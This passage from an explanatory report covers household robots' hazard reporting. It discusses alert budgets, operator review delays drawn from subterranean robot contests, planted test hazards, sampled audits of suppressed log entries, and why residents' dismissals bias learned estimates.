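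The morning's entries can also use up a daily budget before the evening's cooking. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) describes software for the contest's simulated version that spread its reports over the mission according to a schedule. It also limited the reports from any robot with a poor success rate. Pacing suits a search for stationary backpacks, but a household robot needs to report a lit burner immediately. Its budget is safer if it applies to each report and exempts alerts.

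Delays can build up even without a budget. Robinson and colleagues ran 12 missions in which two expert operators either only reviewed detections or also directed the robots. When they only reviewed, they took an average of 1 minute 8 seconds to look at a new detection and another 31 seconds to submit it. When they also directed the robots, these times rose to 1 minute 43 seconds and 1 minute 41 seconds. Being able to steer the robots still helped them find more objects, 90 of 96 compared with 81. A busy resident may be just as slow to get to a new entry on a list, so urgent entries need a separate alert.

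### Testing the system after installation

Thresholds that work in the first month may not work in the tenth, when the furniture, the cameras and the reader's patience have changed. Planted test hazards can measure both factors in the model. With the household's consent, someone puts an empty medicine bottle on a low table, then records whether the robot lists it and whether anybody removes it. Adding a false entry to the report would be easier, but it would test only the reader. Tests should be rare, because residents may start to ignore real hazards if most of the listed ones turn out to be tests.

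In an audit, a reviewer samples entries that went only to the log and judges whether any should have reached the resident. Sampling all these entries at the same rate would be almost useless because hazards among them are so rare. In the invented example, 100 tasks send about 3,200 entries to the log alone. If one task in 20 leaves a hazard, there are about five hazards, of which fewer than one on average goes only to the log. Finding no hazard among 300 randomly chosen entries would show only that hazards make up less than about 1% of the log, which could still mean about 32 hazards.

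A better audit would check every suppressed entry about burners, knives or medicine, plus a random sample of one in 50 of the rest. Each hazard found in the random sample would count as 50 in the estimate. The sample can also reveal dangers that nobody thought to put on the list. No audit of the log can find a hazard that the robot never recorded, so planted hazards are still necessary.

Robots could also learn from what residents dismiss, but a dismissal is poor evidence that an entry was harmless. In CoSTAR's preliminary run, the trained operator was looking for backpacks but rejected a real one that appeared far away in a dark area. MARBLE's trained supervisor was looking for vents but discarded a report as false although it was within four metres of a real vent on DARPA's map.

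Suppose a robot lists 50 burner entries, of which 10 are real hazards. A tired resident acts on five of the hazards and dismisses the other 45 entries. A program that treats each dismissal as "harmless" will estimate that 10% of burner entries are hazardous, when the true share is 20%. It may then move burner entries down the list, where the resident is even more likely to overlook them. If it stops listing them, it gets no more responses that could correct the mistake.

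The developer can use planted hazards to correct the estimate. If residents act on only half of the planted hazards, and treat real ones the same way, the developer can divide the observed 10% by 0.5 to get the true 20%. The robot could also ask why someone dismissed an entry, since "I checked and it's fine" is much better evidence than "not now". For severe hazards, a dismissal should at most silence the current entry, and only after someone or a second sensor has confirmed that the burner is off.
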